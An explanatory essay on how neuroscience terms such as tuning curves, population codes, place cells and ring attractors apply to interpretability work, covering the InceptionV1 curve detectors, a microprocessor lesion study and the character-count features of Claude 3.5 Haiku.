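# Neuroscience terms for network features: place cells, tuning curves and ring attractors

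## What the borrowed terms mean in neuroscience, and what a network feature is

Place cells, tuning curves and ring attractors are neuroscience terms that researchers now also use for artificial neural networks. They do so mostly in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained network stand for and how the network computes with them. For example, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where a line of text will break. They found internal signals for position in the line and compared them to the place cells and boundary cells of mice. Other groups have plotted such signals as tuning curves, or have looked in language models for something like the brain's ring attractors.

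A place cell is a neuron whose firing an electrode can record. Its counterpart in a language model is a direction in the model's activation space, found by training a second network. Whether the same term fits both depends on how much the term implies.

### Receptive fields and tuning curves

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's activity is usually measured by its firing rate, the number of spikes per second. The oldest of the borrowed terms, "receptive field", describes which inputs change that rate. Charles Sherrington used it in 1906 for the area of skin from which he could set off a dog's scratch reflex, and in 1938 Haldan Keffer Hartline began to apply it to single neurons in the frog's retina. A receptive field can now also be a range of sound frequencies or of positions in a room.

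A tuning curve also shows how strongly the neuron responds at each value. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, define it as a plot of the neuron's average firing rate against the relevant properties of the stimulus. To draw one, an experimenter picks a variable, presents each of its values many times and averages the responses, because the number of spikes usually varies even when the stimulus is the same. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, explain the metaphor by comparing a tuned neuron to a radio receiver that selects one station. Their classic example comes from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from the visual cortex of cats around 1960 and found that many neurons there fired most for an edge at one orientation and less as the edge turned away from it.

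A plot of such responses against orientation has the shape of a bell. The standard formula for a bell is the Gaussian,

f(x) = exp(−(x − c)² / 2s²),

where x is the value of the variable, c the neuron's preferred value and s the width of the curve. The response is 1 at the preferred value, about 0.61 at a distance of one width and about 0.14 at two. (For a real neuron one would multiply by a peak firing rate and add some background firing.) For a variable that comes round on itself, such as an angle, theorists use a circular version of the bell or a plain cosine.

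Such a neuron can be read as a detector for the value c only when its responses are noisy, according to Butts and Goldman, who calculated how much a neuron's response narrows down what the stimulus was. With little noise, a model neuron with its peak at 0° best encoded stimuli about 37° to either side. These lie close to the steepest parts of the curve, where a small change of stimulus alters the firing rate most. At the peak, the slope is zero. When they raised the noise fourfold, the best-encoded stimulus moved to the peak.

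### Population codes, with a worked example

Even without noise, a single neuron with a bell-shaped tuning curve leaves the stimulus ambiguous, because it responds equally to two values the same distance above and below its preferred one. A population code removes this ambiguity by encoding the value in the joint activity of many units with overlapping tuning curves.

Suppose three units respond most strongly to the values 40, 50 and 60, each with a tuning curve of width 10, and the true value is 47. The units could be neurons tuned to a rat's position along a track, in centimetres, or network features tuned to the number of characters since the last line break. The arithmetic is the same in both cases.

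| Preferred value | Response at 47 | Response at 53 | Change from 47 to 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.78 | 0.43 | −0.06 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.96 | +0.02 |
| 60 | 0.43 | 0.78 | +0.06 |

No single response is enough to identify the value as 47. The unit that prefers 50 is the most active, so someone who looked only at which unit was most active would guess 50. That unit would be just as active at 53, but the responses of the other two units show which side of 50 the value is on.

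One way to combine the three is to average the preferred values, each weighted by its unit's response: (40 × 0.78 + 50 × 0.96 + 60 × 0.43) / (0.78 + 0.96 + 0.43), or about 48.4. This is higher than the true value of 47 because the unit at 60 raises the average and there is no unit at 30 to offset it. Adding units at 20, 30, 70 and 80 brings the average to 47.0. *Approximate Methods for State-Space Models* (2010) states that, for neurons tuned to directions of movement, such a weighted sum is generally biased unless the preferred directions are evenly spread.

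The value can also be calculated from the responses of two units. The logarithm of the ratio of two Gaussian curves of equal width is a straight line in x, because the squared terms cancel. For the units at 40 and 50, it equals (45 − x)/10. The unrounded responses give −0.2, so x is exactly 47. This method requires knowing the shape of the curves, and it is more sensitive to errors. If the response of the unit at 50 is 5 per cent too high, the ratio estimate changes by about 0.5 and the weighted average by less than 0.1.

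The last column of the table matches what Butts and Goldman found for low noise. The most active unit, the one at 50, hardly changes as the value goes from 47 to 48, while its neighbours change more than twice as much. If all three units have equal, independent Gaussian noise, how precisely a reader can tell nearby values apart depends on the sum of their squared slopes. Statisticians call this sum the Fisher information, and Kriegeskorte and Wei explain it at length. The unit at 50 contributes only about 12 per cent of it.

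*Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* (Tsytsarev, Volnova et al., 2025) traces the idea to theories of colour vision, and to Thomas Young's 1802 proposal that the eye has three kinds of receptor, each most sensitive to its own part of the spectrum. The best-known modern case is the work of Apostolos Georgopoulos and his collaborators on the motor cortex of monkeys in the 1980s. In the notation of *Functional architecture of M1 cells encoding movement direction*, each cell's firing follows a cosine, b + k cos(θ − θ_PD), where θ is the direction of the arm's movement, θ_PD the cell's preferred direction, b its mean rate and k the extra firing at the preferred direction. Georgopoulos added up the preferred directions of many cells, weighted by their activity, and the resulting "population vector" predicted which way the arm moved.

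A population code can consist of only a few neurons. The medicinal leech has four pressure-sensitive neurons in each body segment, with cosine tuning curves spaced evenly around the body. Tsytsarev and colleagues report that experimenters could use these neurons' spike counts to estimate where something had touched the animal to within 3 per cent of a full circle. The leech bends away from a touch with an error of about 8 per cent. The experimenters' estimate was thus more accurate than the leech's response, so the information an outsider can read from a population may differ from the information the circuit uses.

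### Cells for places, edges and directions

In 1971 John O'Keefe and his student Dostrovsky described recordings from the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is involved in memory, in freely moving rats. Only 8 of the 76 presumed neurons responded to the animal's location, according to Burgess (2014) in *The 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*. O'Keefe nevertheless named the responsive cells place cells, encouraged that the last seven cells recorded were all of this kind. Later work supported him, and he received half of the 2014 prize. A place cell fires at a high rate when the animal enters one small part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field, and is almost silent elsewhere. It is in effect a neuron with a tuning curve over location. Theorists still start from this description. *Hyperbolic Neural Population Geometry Benefits Computation* (2026), for example,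 models each hippocampal neuron by a tuning curve over possible locations and the population as the vector of all the firing rates. Matt Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded enough place cells at once to reconstruct the rat's position from their activity.

Neuroscientists now associate the term "place cell" with more than the shape of the cell's field. The fields rotate when experimenters rotate distant landmarks, but the cells keep firing in their places after the landmarks are removed. In a different environment, a place cell may stop firing or fire in an unrelated location, which neuroscientists call remapping. Dickmann, Korte and colleagues (2026), in *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance*, add that place cells keep firing in complete darkness, and that cells with adjacent fields are not necessarily next to each other in the hippocampus. O'Keefe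 proposed early on that the signal draws on both sensory input and path integration, in which the animal adds up its own movements.

Boundary cells were hypothesized before they were found. Lever (2026) gives an insider's account from O'Keefe's laboratory in *(Remembering) Vector Coding of Boundaries and Objects in the Subiculum*. O'Keefe and Neil Burgess had moved rats between four rectangular boxes of different proportions, expecting the place cells to remap. Most of them instead fired at corresponding spots, such as the south-west corner of every box. Burgess reproduced this in a model, published in 1996, that treated a place cell as a thresholded sum of up to four Gaussian tuning curves, each peaking at a particular distance from one wall. The model suggested that neurons with those individual curves might exist, and in 2003 Lever began to find them in the subiculum, a region next to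 the hippocampus. These neurons, now called boundary vector cells, each fire when a boundary lies at a certain distance in a certain direction, say 30 cm to the east. The looser term "boundary cell" covers both these and border cells, which fire close to an edge and were described by Trygve Solstad and colleagues in 2008.

The model also went beyond describing firing patterns by predicting that a new wall in the middle of the box should give a boundary cell a second field. Stewart, Jeewajee and colleagues (2014), in *Boundary coding in the rat subiculum*, inserted a barrier and saw the extra field in most of the cells that fired near the perimeter. The cells typically responded to a sheer drop as they did to a wall, although the two look and feel quite different to a rat.

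A ring attractor is a circuit of neurons that feed back on each other and have a ring of stable states. The circuit's own dynamics can hold its activity at any point on the ring. William Skaggs, Kechen Zhang and other theorists proposed it in the mid-1990s for head-direction cells, each of which fires when an animal faces a particular direction. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, consider the head-direction system arguably the best evidence of such dynamics in any brain.

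### Tokens, the residual stream and features

Most of today's language models are transformers, networks that receive text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one, which the model receives as an integer. Gurnee and colleagues point out that these integers are the model's only sensory input, so the model has to learn even how many letters a word has.

The transformer keeps a long vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a "query" vector from the current token's stream and a "key" vector from the stream of the current token and each earlier one. It scores how well each key matches the query and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to add a weighted sum of vectors computed from those tokens' streams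 to the current token's stream. The rest of the layer processes each token's vector separately.

Single coordinates of the residual stream seldom correspond to anything a person would recognise, so researchers look for directions that do. Their most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the first one's activity vectors from a few entries of a large dictionary. In the notation of Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, it turns an activity vector x into a list of strengths z = ReLU(xW), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and rebuilds the vector as zD. Training adjusts the encoder W and the dictionary D to make

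‖x − zD‖² + λR(z)

as small as possible. The first term is the error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty, with weight λ, that keeps most of the strengths in z at zero. Each entry of z belongs to one feature. The encoder holds the direction along which one measures the feature, and the dictionary holds the direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction.

A feature thus has a strength on every token, so a researcher can average that strength at each value of some variable and plot the result. Gurnee and colleagues obtained their tuning curves this way, using the character count of the line as the variable. Physiologists use the same procedure with firing rate instead of activation. Features themselves resemble neurons less closely, because a rat's neurons exist before anyone records from them, while features are produced by a training run and can differ in the next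 one.

When a quantity varies continuously, the activity that represents it tends to lie along a curve or surface, called a feature manifold. Bhalla and colleagues gave the open model Llama 3.1 8B template sentences that differed only in a temperature, an age or a day of the week, and found smooth shapes in its activity. When they pushed the activity from its average for Wednesday towards its average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, so the shape has some effect on behaviour. They say the word "manifold" is "partly hope", since nobody has shown that real activity meets the mathematical definition.

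Kriegeskorte and Wei use the same idea for brains. In the three-unit example, the three responses can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. As x runs from 40 to 60, the point moves along a curved path from (1, 0.61, 0.14) to (0.14, 0.61, 1). This path is the manifold, and each tuning curve gives one of the point's coordinates at each value of x. Units that each respond along one stretch of such a path are said to tile it.

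A dictionary feature has an index number but no name, so researchers usually give it a short written label, such as "newline" or "end of line". A person or, more often, another language model writes the label after looking at the passages where the feature is strongest. Those passages show only the top of the tuning curve, and the label can miss the variable the feature responds to altogether. Suppose a feature peaks 50 characters into a line. Its strongest examples would be unrelated words from texts with fixed line widths, and a labeller who did not count characters would be unlikely to see what they share. Bhalla and colleagues warn more generally that someone who inspects one direction of a manifold in isolation may find no meaning in it, or a false one.

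### What a borrowed term can claim

When a network researcher uses one of these terms, we can ask what it lets them say that an ordinary concept word would leave out, and which claims about mechanism it implies, tested or not.

The benefit of borrowing terms is clearest with the tuning curve. "Tuned to 50 characters with a width of 10" specifies a variable, a preferred value and a precision, whereas "position in the line" gives only a topic. The more specific description can be checked against text. The response at 60 characters should be about 0.6 of the maximum, and if the feature belongs to a population code, other features should respond more strongly at higher counts. "Place cell" carries the most unintended implications. A reader who knows the hippocampus may take the name to imply remapping, firing that survives the loss of landmarks, or path integration, when the researcher measured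 only a peak in the feature's activity.

An analogy between a network and a brain can hold at three levels. The weakest is the response profile, where a network unit and a neuron have tuning curves of the same shape. Kriegeskorte and Wei consider the tuning curve a useful first description, but caution that treating it as a computational mechanism draws attention away from context and the state of the surrounding network.

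The geometry of a whole population is the set of distances between its response patterns for every pair of values. Once the noise is known, the tuning curves determine this geometry, and details such as their width matter a great deal. If the tuning curves for edge orientation are narrow, the responses to two edges 30° apart can be as far apart as the responses to two edges 90° apart. Wide curves place the patterns nearly on a circle, where the 30° pair is much closer. The geometry does not determine the tuning curves, however. Rotating the whole set of response patterns leaves every distance unchanged, but it turns each unit's tuning curve into a mixture of the old ones, which may no longer look like a bell. This matters more for networks than for brains, because a sparse autoencoder determines the axes. Bhalla and colleagues think this ambiguity explains why two training runs on the same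 activity can yield different features, since several dictionaries can tile one manifold equally well.

The strongest claim is about the circuit that produces the responses, and neither tuning nor geometry is enough to establish it. Khona and Fiete note that a population can show low-dimensional activity merely because its input is low-dimensional or because a feedforward projection made it so. They therefore ask for evidence that the same states persist without that input, for example during sleep. The three units in the example would respond with 0.78, 0.96 and 0.43 whether they were receiving the value 47 from outside, had added it up from a series of steps, or were holding it in a feedback loop after the input had stopped. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter has to cut off the input or disturb the activity and observe what follows. This is laborious in a rat but comparatively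 easy in a transformer, where researchers can overwrite any part of the residual stream and run the same text again.

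## Tuning curves in an image classifier and a microprocessor

In 2017, two neuroscientists drew tuning curves for the transistors of a computer chip to test their field's methods, and learned very little about how the chip computes. In 2020 and 2021, a group based mostly at OpenAI drew tuning curves for neurons in an image classifier and then explained them from the network's weights. Both groups could record and alter any part of their system, so a shortage of data cannot explain why the outcomes differed so much.

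### Ten neurons that respond to curves

InceptionV1, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. It is a convolutional network, in which each layer applies the same set of neurons at every position of a grid over the image. A neuron adds up activations from the layer below, each multiplied by a weight, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The units in this work are mostly single neurons, so nobody had to train a second network to find them.

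Most researchers accepted that image classifiers contain edge detectors, but many doubted claims about neurons that detect ears or faces. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) therefore used curve detectors, an intermediate case, as its leading example. These neurons are in an early layer called mixed3b and respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues took several of their methods from visual neuroscience, and they thank Brian Wandell for challenging them in 2019 about not using tuning curves.

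Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) describe the measurements on ten of these neurons in *Curve Detectors*. They rotated photographs that made one neuron fire and recorded how the whole family responded at each angle. Each neuron's response formed a roughly Gaussian bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, another started.

Photographs differ in much besides orientation, and they can be altered in only a limited number of ways. The group therefore also drew curves from scratch, as physiologists do when they test neurons in the visual cortex. They varied the orientation and curvature of the drawings and plotted each neuron's response as a heat map over the two. Some of these simple drawings raised a neuron's response to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The region of strong response was a triangle, because the neurons responded strongly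 to a wider range of orientations when the drawn curve bent more sharply. This happens because a sharply bent arc contains more orientations, up to a full circle, which contains all of them. The width of such a neuron's tuning curve for orientation therefore depends on the curvature of the drawings used to measure it.

The triangles were also ragged. A barely perceptible change in a drawing could shift the response by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues take this as a sign that the detectors are fragile. The smooth bump describes a neuron's typical behaviour, and its response to a single image can be very different.

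They also checked whether the neurons would respond to any shape in the right orientation. When they drew angles instead of arcs, the neurons responded most strongly when the angle most resembled the preferred curve, and the response grew as they rounded off the corner.

### What the curves add to the label

The term "curve detector" names only a kind of stimulus. Tuning curves also show how each neuron's response varies with orientation, including its preferred orientation, the range over which it fires, and the overlap with its neighbours. Neuron 379, the one Cammarata and colleagues studied most closely, is close to its firing threshold for curves about 45° away from its preferred orientation, and curves further off inhibit it. If all ten neurons were like this and evenly spaced, 36° apart, any curve would be within 18° of some neuron's preferred orientation, and at least two neurons would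 respond to it. If one of these neurons were missing, a curve at its preferred orientation would be 36° from the nearest two, and both would respond weakly.

The tuning curve also shows the range over which the variable repeats. A straight line looks the same after half a turn, but a curve bends the opposite way. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, confirmed this difference in mixed3b with a variant of the sparse autoencoder. This variant uses the layer's activity for an original image to reconstruct its activity for 32 versions of that image (16 rotations and their mirror images). Each feature then has a separate direction for each rotation. These directions repeated only after 360° for curve features, but after 180° for a line feature.

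Many of the photographs that excite neuron 379 most are of clocks, so a label based on its strongest examples might have been completely wrong. To find out what the neuron responds to in general, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The neuron was highly selective for curves when it fired strongly, but it rarely did. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of its average output. The group attributes the rest to noisy images and labelling errors, since many of the images that Cammarata had not classed as curves turned out to contain faint ones.

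The experimenter still chooses the variable, and can choose the wrong one. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) gives *Curve Detectors* as an example of a stimulus attribute found by hand. When tested on drawn curves, neuron 406 in the next layer, 4a, seems to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responds unexpectedly at two other angles. Photographs explain these extra responses by showing that the neuron responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues think it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. Its tuning curve for orientation was accurate, but orientation in the plane of the image was a poor description of what the neuron responds to.

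### From the tuning to the weights

To find out what produces the tuning in mixed3b, Olah and colleagues looked at the connections from the layer below, mixed3a, which has smaller and less selective curve detectors. Each pair of neurons, one from each layer, has a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. They found that when both neurons prefer similar orientations, the large positive weights in the grid trace the curve. The mixed3b neuron therefore adds up evidence from small detectors at each point along the arc. When the two prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative, which explains why an opposing curve inhibits the mixed3b neuron. This may also explain why detectors in mixed3a still respond weakly to a curve turned by 180°, while those in mixed3b do not.

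Detectors with other preferred orientations have the same pattern of weights, rotated to match. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show this for four detectors 90° apart, which they chose for their clean weights.

A stricter test was to build the circuit without training. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set all the weights of a small network by hand, based on their understanding of the original. On synthetic curves with a range of radii and orientations, the handmade neurons responded approximately as the trained ones do. The proposed mechanism is therefore sufficient to produce this kind of tuning. The trained neurons may do more, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge many smaller weights whose role they do not understand.

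Nobody could have inferred this mechanism from the tuning curves alone, as another family of neurons shows. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth or blurred area on the other. Together, their preferred orientations also cover the full circle. The paper notes that more than one circuit could produce this property. Curve detectors get their orientation from inputs that are already oriented, whereas the main inputs to these neurons are texture detectors with little orientation preference of their own. Each neuron receives positive weights from fine-texture detectors on one side and smooth-texture detectors on the other, and the arrangement of the two sides sets its preferred orientation.

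In the brain, too, orientation tuning can have more than one source. The visual cortex receives inputs from the thalamus that have circular receptive fields, so the cortex has to create the orientation selectivity itself. *Orientation tuning* (2002), a commentary in the journal *Neuron*, attributes this selectivity to both the arrangement of those inputs and the local circuits of the cortex. It reports evidence from Schummers and colleagues that the local mechanisms vary with the organisation of the surrounding orientation map. The term "orientation-tuned" therefore cannot imply a single mechanism when researchers apply it to a network.

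The resemblance between networks and brains is better documented for responses. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair tested single units of an image classifier as a physiologist would and found many whose selectivity for the curvature of a boundary approached that of neurons in V4, a mid-level visual area. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in three other well-known image networks and in models trained on pictures of places, which suggests that such detectors are useful for vision in general. Neither result bears on whether the cortex builds its curve detectors in the same way.

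### The missing orientations

Cammarata and colleagues plotted the tuning curves of their ten neurons around a circle, with orientation as the angle and activation as the distance from the centre. They claim that the neurons cover all orientations, but the plot has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Part of their explanation was that the layer also contains "double curve" neurons, each of which responds to curves in two quite different orientations and helps to fill the gaps.

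A double-curve neuron complicates a population code because its activity alone cannot show which of the two curves is present. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things. They usually explain such neurons by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. If superposition occurs here, the missing curve detectors should exist as directions in the layer's activity rather than as single neurons.

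In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find several of the missing detectors. The autoencoder had eight dictionary entries for each neuron, and Gorton trained it on the part of mixed3b that holds most of the known curve detectors. When Gorton tested the features on synthetic curves like those in the earlier work, some closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves at orientations where the radial plot had a gap.

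Gorton also decomposed one of the double-curve neurons. It split mainly into a detector for each of the two curves and a third feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, while the maximum activations of the two single-curve features grew.

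The paper describes itself as a very early report. It gives examples rather than a systematic survey and does not settle how many curve detectors there are. Gorton later mentioned evidence that the curve features form a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues note that, if so, the features are not the independent directions that users of sparse autoencoders often assume. Still, the search had a definite target only because somebody had plotted the neurons' responses against orientation, since labeling ten units "curve detector" would not have shown that any were missing.

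### A chip as a test animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely and the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A team called Visual6502 had photographed the chip through a microscope, identified 3,510 transistors and worked out how they connect, accurately enough to simulate every transistor. Jonas and Kording ran the opening ten seconds of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as three behaviours of an animal. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games.

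They counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike. For each tuning curve, they summed a transistor's spikes over the previous 100 time steps and plotted the average against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, and some had a single bell-shaped peak of the kind physiologists look for.

None of the five transistors that Jonas and Kording show is directly connected with the brightness of the pixel to be drawn. They suggest that the tuning probably comes from differences between stages of the game. If a transistor happens to be more active during a stage with a dark screen, its activity will go up as brightness goes down, even though neither affects the other. They add that a neuron can appear tuned to a quantity whether it computes that quantity or lies upstream or downstream of the computation.

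The curve-detector experiments were better protected against this error. Cammarata and colleagues set the orientation of each drawing, so when a neuron's response changed with orientation, the change in the drawing had caused it. In the chip study, brightness was an output that Jonas and Kording observed but did not control. A tuning curve looks the same in both situations, so readers need to know how the experimenter obtained it to tell whether the variable drives the response.

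Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, then checked whether each game still reached its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. By the conventions of lesion studies, some of those 186 would be called Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions such as adding binary digits, which one game happened to need during start-up and another did not.

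Analysing all the transistors together helped only a little. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of the whole chip to six components and found that some of them followed the processor's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but finding them did not explain how the chip processes information. A student of electrical engineering would explain this in terms of the chip's operations and parts, not the brightness of the screen. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and passes numbers from its registers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, each of which is made of a few transistors.

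### Are a chip's parts comparable to neurons?

Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the same methods to be more meaningful on brains than on processors, since brains also contain many modules that can switch their input and output properties. They hold this view despite listing many differences that could be raised as objections. Brains are slower, noisier and far more parallel, a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and evolution does not work like a small team of designers.

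One reason, according to a neuroscientist's essay, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, is that engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer independent, so that the same hardware can run any program and a games programmer need not think about transistors. There is therefore little point in correlating a transistor's activity with what happens on the screen. Brains and trained networks lack this separation. Training gradually changes all of a network's weights together to improve its overall output, and the essay conjectures that this ties individual units more closely to things in the outside world. Its main evidence is that researchers who record from and intervene on neural networks find many interpretable units, whereas Jonas and Kording found almost none in the chip.

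The conjecture is plausible and fits the lesion results, since whether a transistor matters to a game depends on the program that is running. But it supports only a general expectation that tuning will be more informative in a trained network, not the conclusion that a particular tuned unit does what its tuning suggests. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Its tuning curve for the angle of a cat's face might look clean, but it would not show the neuron's response to cars.

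Jonas and Kording also had a complete wiring diagram, so access to the connections alone does not explain the difference. An algorithm that grouped some of the chip's transistors by their connections produced reasonable-looking types but did not explain how the chip computes. Olah and colleagues could interpret the weights of InceptionV1 because they already knew what the neurons at both ends of a connection respond to. Knowing the tuning of the small curve detectors in mixed3a let them interpret a 5 × 5 grid of weights as a rule for assembling a larger curve. Jonas and Kording think a better theory would have helped most with the chip. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for them.

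A neuron's tuning curve does not show how the network uses that neuron. For the curve detectors, the outgoing weights show part of this. Neurons in the next layer combine curve detectors of different orientations to detect circles, and others use them to detect spirals and three-dimensional shapes. These weights show what later neurons receive, but not how much the final classification depends on it. Measuring that would require silencing the curve detectors, counting the photographs the network then gets wrong, and checking which ones they are. Relying on the drop in accuracy alone would repeat the mistake of the Donkey Kong transistor.

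## Place cells and the character-count features of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues found ten features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track the number of characters since the last line break. They compare these features to place cells in an animal on a narrow track, where its position is a single number. They also removed the signal from the model and checked which predictions got worse.

Much of the text that language models learn from has lines of a fixed maximum width, such as source code, email archives, scanned articles and court rulings. A model can't see the margin, so to predict where a line ends, it has to work out from its tokens whether the next word still fits. Even small models learn to do this. Eric Michaud and collaborators sorted the skills of a 70-million-parameter language model into clusters, and line breaking in fixed-width text was among the top 400.

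The group's main example is a sentence about chemical elements, broken into lines of at most 50 characters. The last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten more characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the line has to break. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

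For systematic tests, the researchers replaced the line breaks in prose with new ones at the last word boundary within a fixed width. The widths ranged from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

### Ten features with widening ranges

The group took the features from a dictionary of 10 million, trained with a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. On the last word of the aluminium example, two of the active features seemed to respond at about 35–55 and 45–65 characters. These ranges are approximate, since the count at that word is 42, just below the second range. To find more such features, the group plotted every feature's tuning curve against the character count. Ten features had smooth curves that varied strongly with the count. For most counts, two of the ten are active, one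 weakening as the next strengthens.

Before this test, the group had dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines, but could not tell them apart by reading the passages that activated them. Only the tuning curves showed how the features differed.

The ten features do not seem to be an accident of one training run, because dictionaries of three different sizes produced features with very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues therefore call this division of the line "in some sense canonical". They suspect that the start of the line anchors the division, since no count can be lower than zero. The similar ranges do not show whether a sparse dictionary would cut any smooth signal into pieces like these.

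Comparing the character-count features to place cells on a track describes their responses well, since both sets of units tile a continuous variable. A typical place field on a laboratory track is about 33 cm long in mice and 40 cm in rats, according to *Comparing Mouse and Rat Hippocampal Place Cell Activities and Firing Sequences*.

The ranges of the count features also widen as the count increases, which Gurnee and colleagues call dilation. They cite research on number perception for this. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* describes neurons in humans, monkeys and crows that each respond most to a particular number of dots, with broader tuning curves for larger numbers. *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges* reports the same widening in every participant's brain maps of number. Piazza, Izard and colleagues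 (2004), in *Tuning curves for approximate numerosity in the human intraparietal sulcus*, concluded that humans encode approximate number on a compressed internal scale.

The standard model of such compression is a logarithmic scale. Cao, Bladon and colleagues (2022) work out what this scale requires in *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed*. Suppose the units of a population peak at t₀, t₀b, t₀b² and so on, where b is greater than 1. If t₀ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the peaks lie at 1, 2, 4 and 8. The gap between a peak at t and the next one is (b − 1)t, which grows in proportion to t. For neighbouring curves to overlap equally everywhere, their widths must also grow in proportion to t.

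If the count features had constant width on a logarithmic scale, one that peaks at 100 characters would be twice as wide as one that peaks at 50. Gurnee and colleagues describe the widths as "slowly dilating" and do not fit a formula to them. The two ranges they quote, 35–55 and 45–65, are equally wide. Like the tuning curves of number neurons, the features get wider at higher counts, but it is not known whether they follow the same law.

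Cao and colleagues studied time cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire one after another during a delay. Their rats ran on a treadmill for eight seconds while remembering an object. Across 131 time cells, response width grew linearly with the time since the delay began, and the peaks were evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. Time cells may match the count features at least as closely as place cells do. They fire in a sequence that restarts at an event and runs in one direction, with responses that widen along the way, much as the count features do after each line break.

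The same study describes an error that can affect any tuning curve built from averages. If a cell's peak comes at slightly different times on different trials, the average is wider than the response on any single trial. In these rats the scatter grew with the delay, and Cao and colleagues needed a statistical model of individual trials to show that the responses themselves also widened. The curves of the count features are averages over many texts. Suppose a feature has a Gaussian curve of width 8 in each text, but its peak typically shifts by 6 characters from one text to the next. The average curve then has a width of √(8² + 6²) = 10. If Haiku's count becomes less accurate late in the line, such shifts could produce some of the dilation. Gurnee and colleagues do not separate this effect from widening within individual texts.

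Place fields can widen too. Tanni, de Cothi and Barry (2022), in *State transitions in the statistically stable place cell population*, recorded 629 place cells while rats foraged in four boxes of up to 8.75 square metres. Fields were small and numerous near the walls, and larger and sparser in the middle. Tanni and colleagues call this widening "Weber's law-like" and link it to vision, because population activity changed fastest where the rat's view changed fastest (correlation 0.60). The start of a line may act somewhat like a wall. But place fields get small again near the far wall of a box, while the count features keep widening. The end of the line comes at a different count in each document, and Haiku has separate features for the distance to it.

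### The curve behind the features

The group also studied the count with probes, which are simple predictors trained to read a known quantity from the model's activity. Their first probes failed because they were trained on quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. Probes worked well once the group used the features to choose what to predict. A linear probe, which predicts the count from a weighted sum of the residual stream's coordinates, accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variance in the count after layer 1 (R² = 0.985). If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical error would be about 5 characters.

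A linear probe can succeed whether the model stores the count along a straight line or a curve. On a spiral staircase, for example, you can tell how many steps a person has climbed from how high they are. To find the actual shape, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after layer 2 at each of the 150 counts and looked for the directions in which these averages differ most. Six directions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance. Plotted along the first three, the averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix, and the other three show a more complicated twist.

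The ten features describe the same curve. When the group rebuilt the activity from these features alone, the result followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. The two or three features active at a given count show where on the curve the activity lies.

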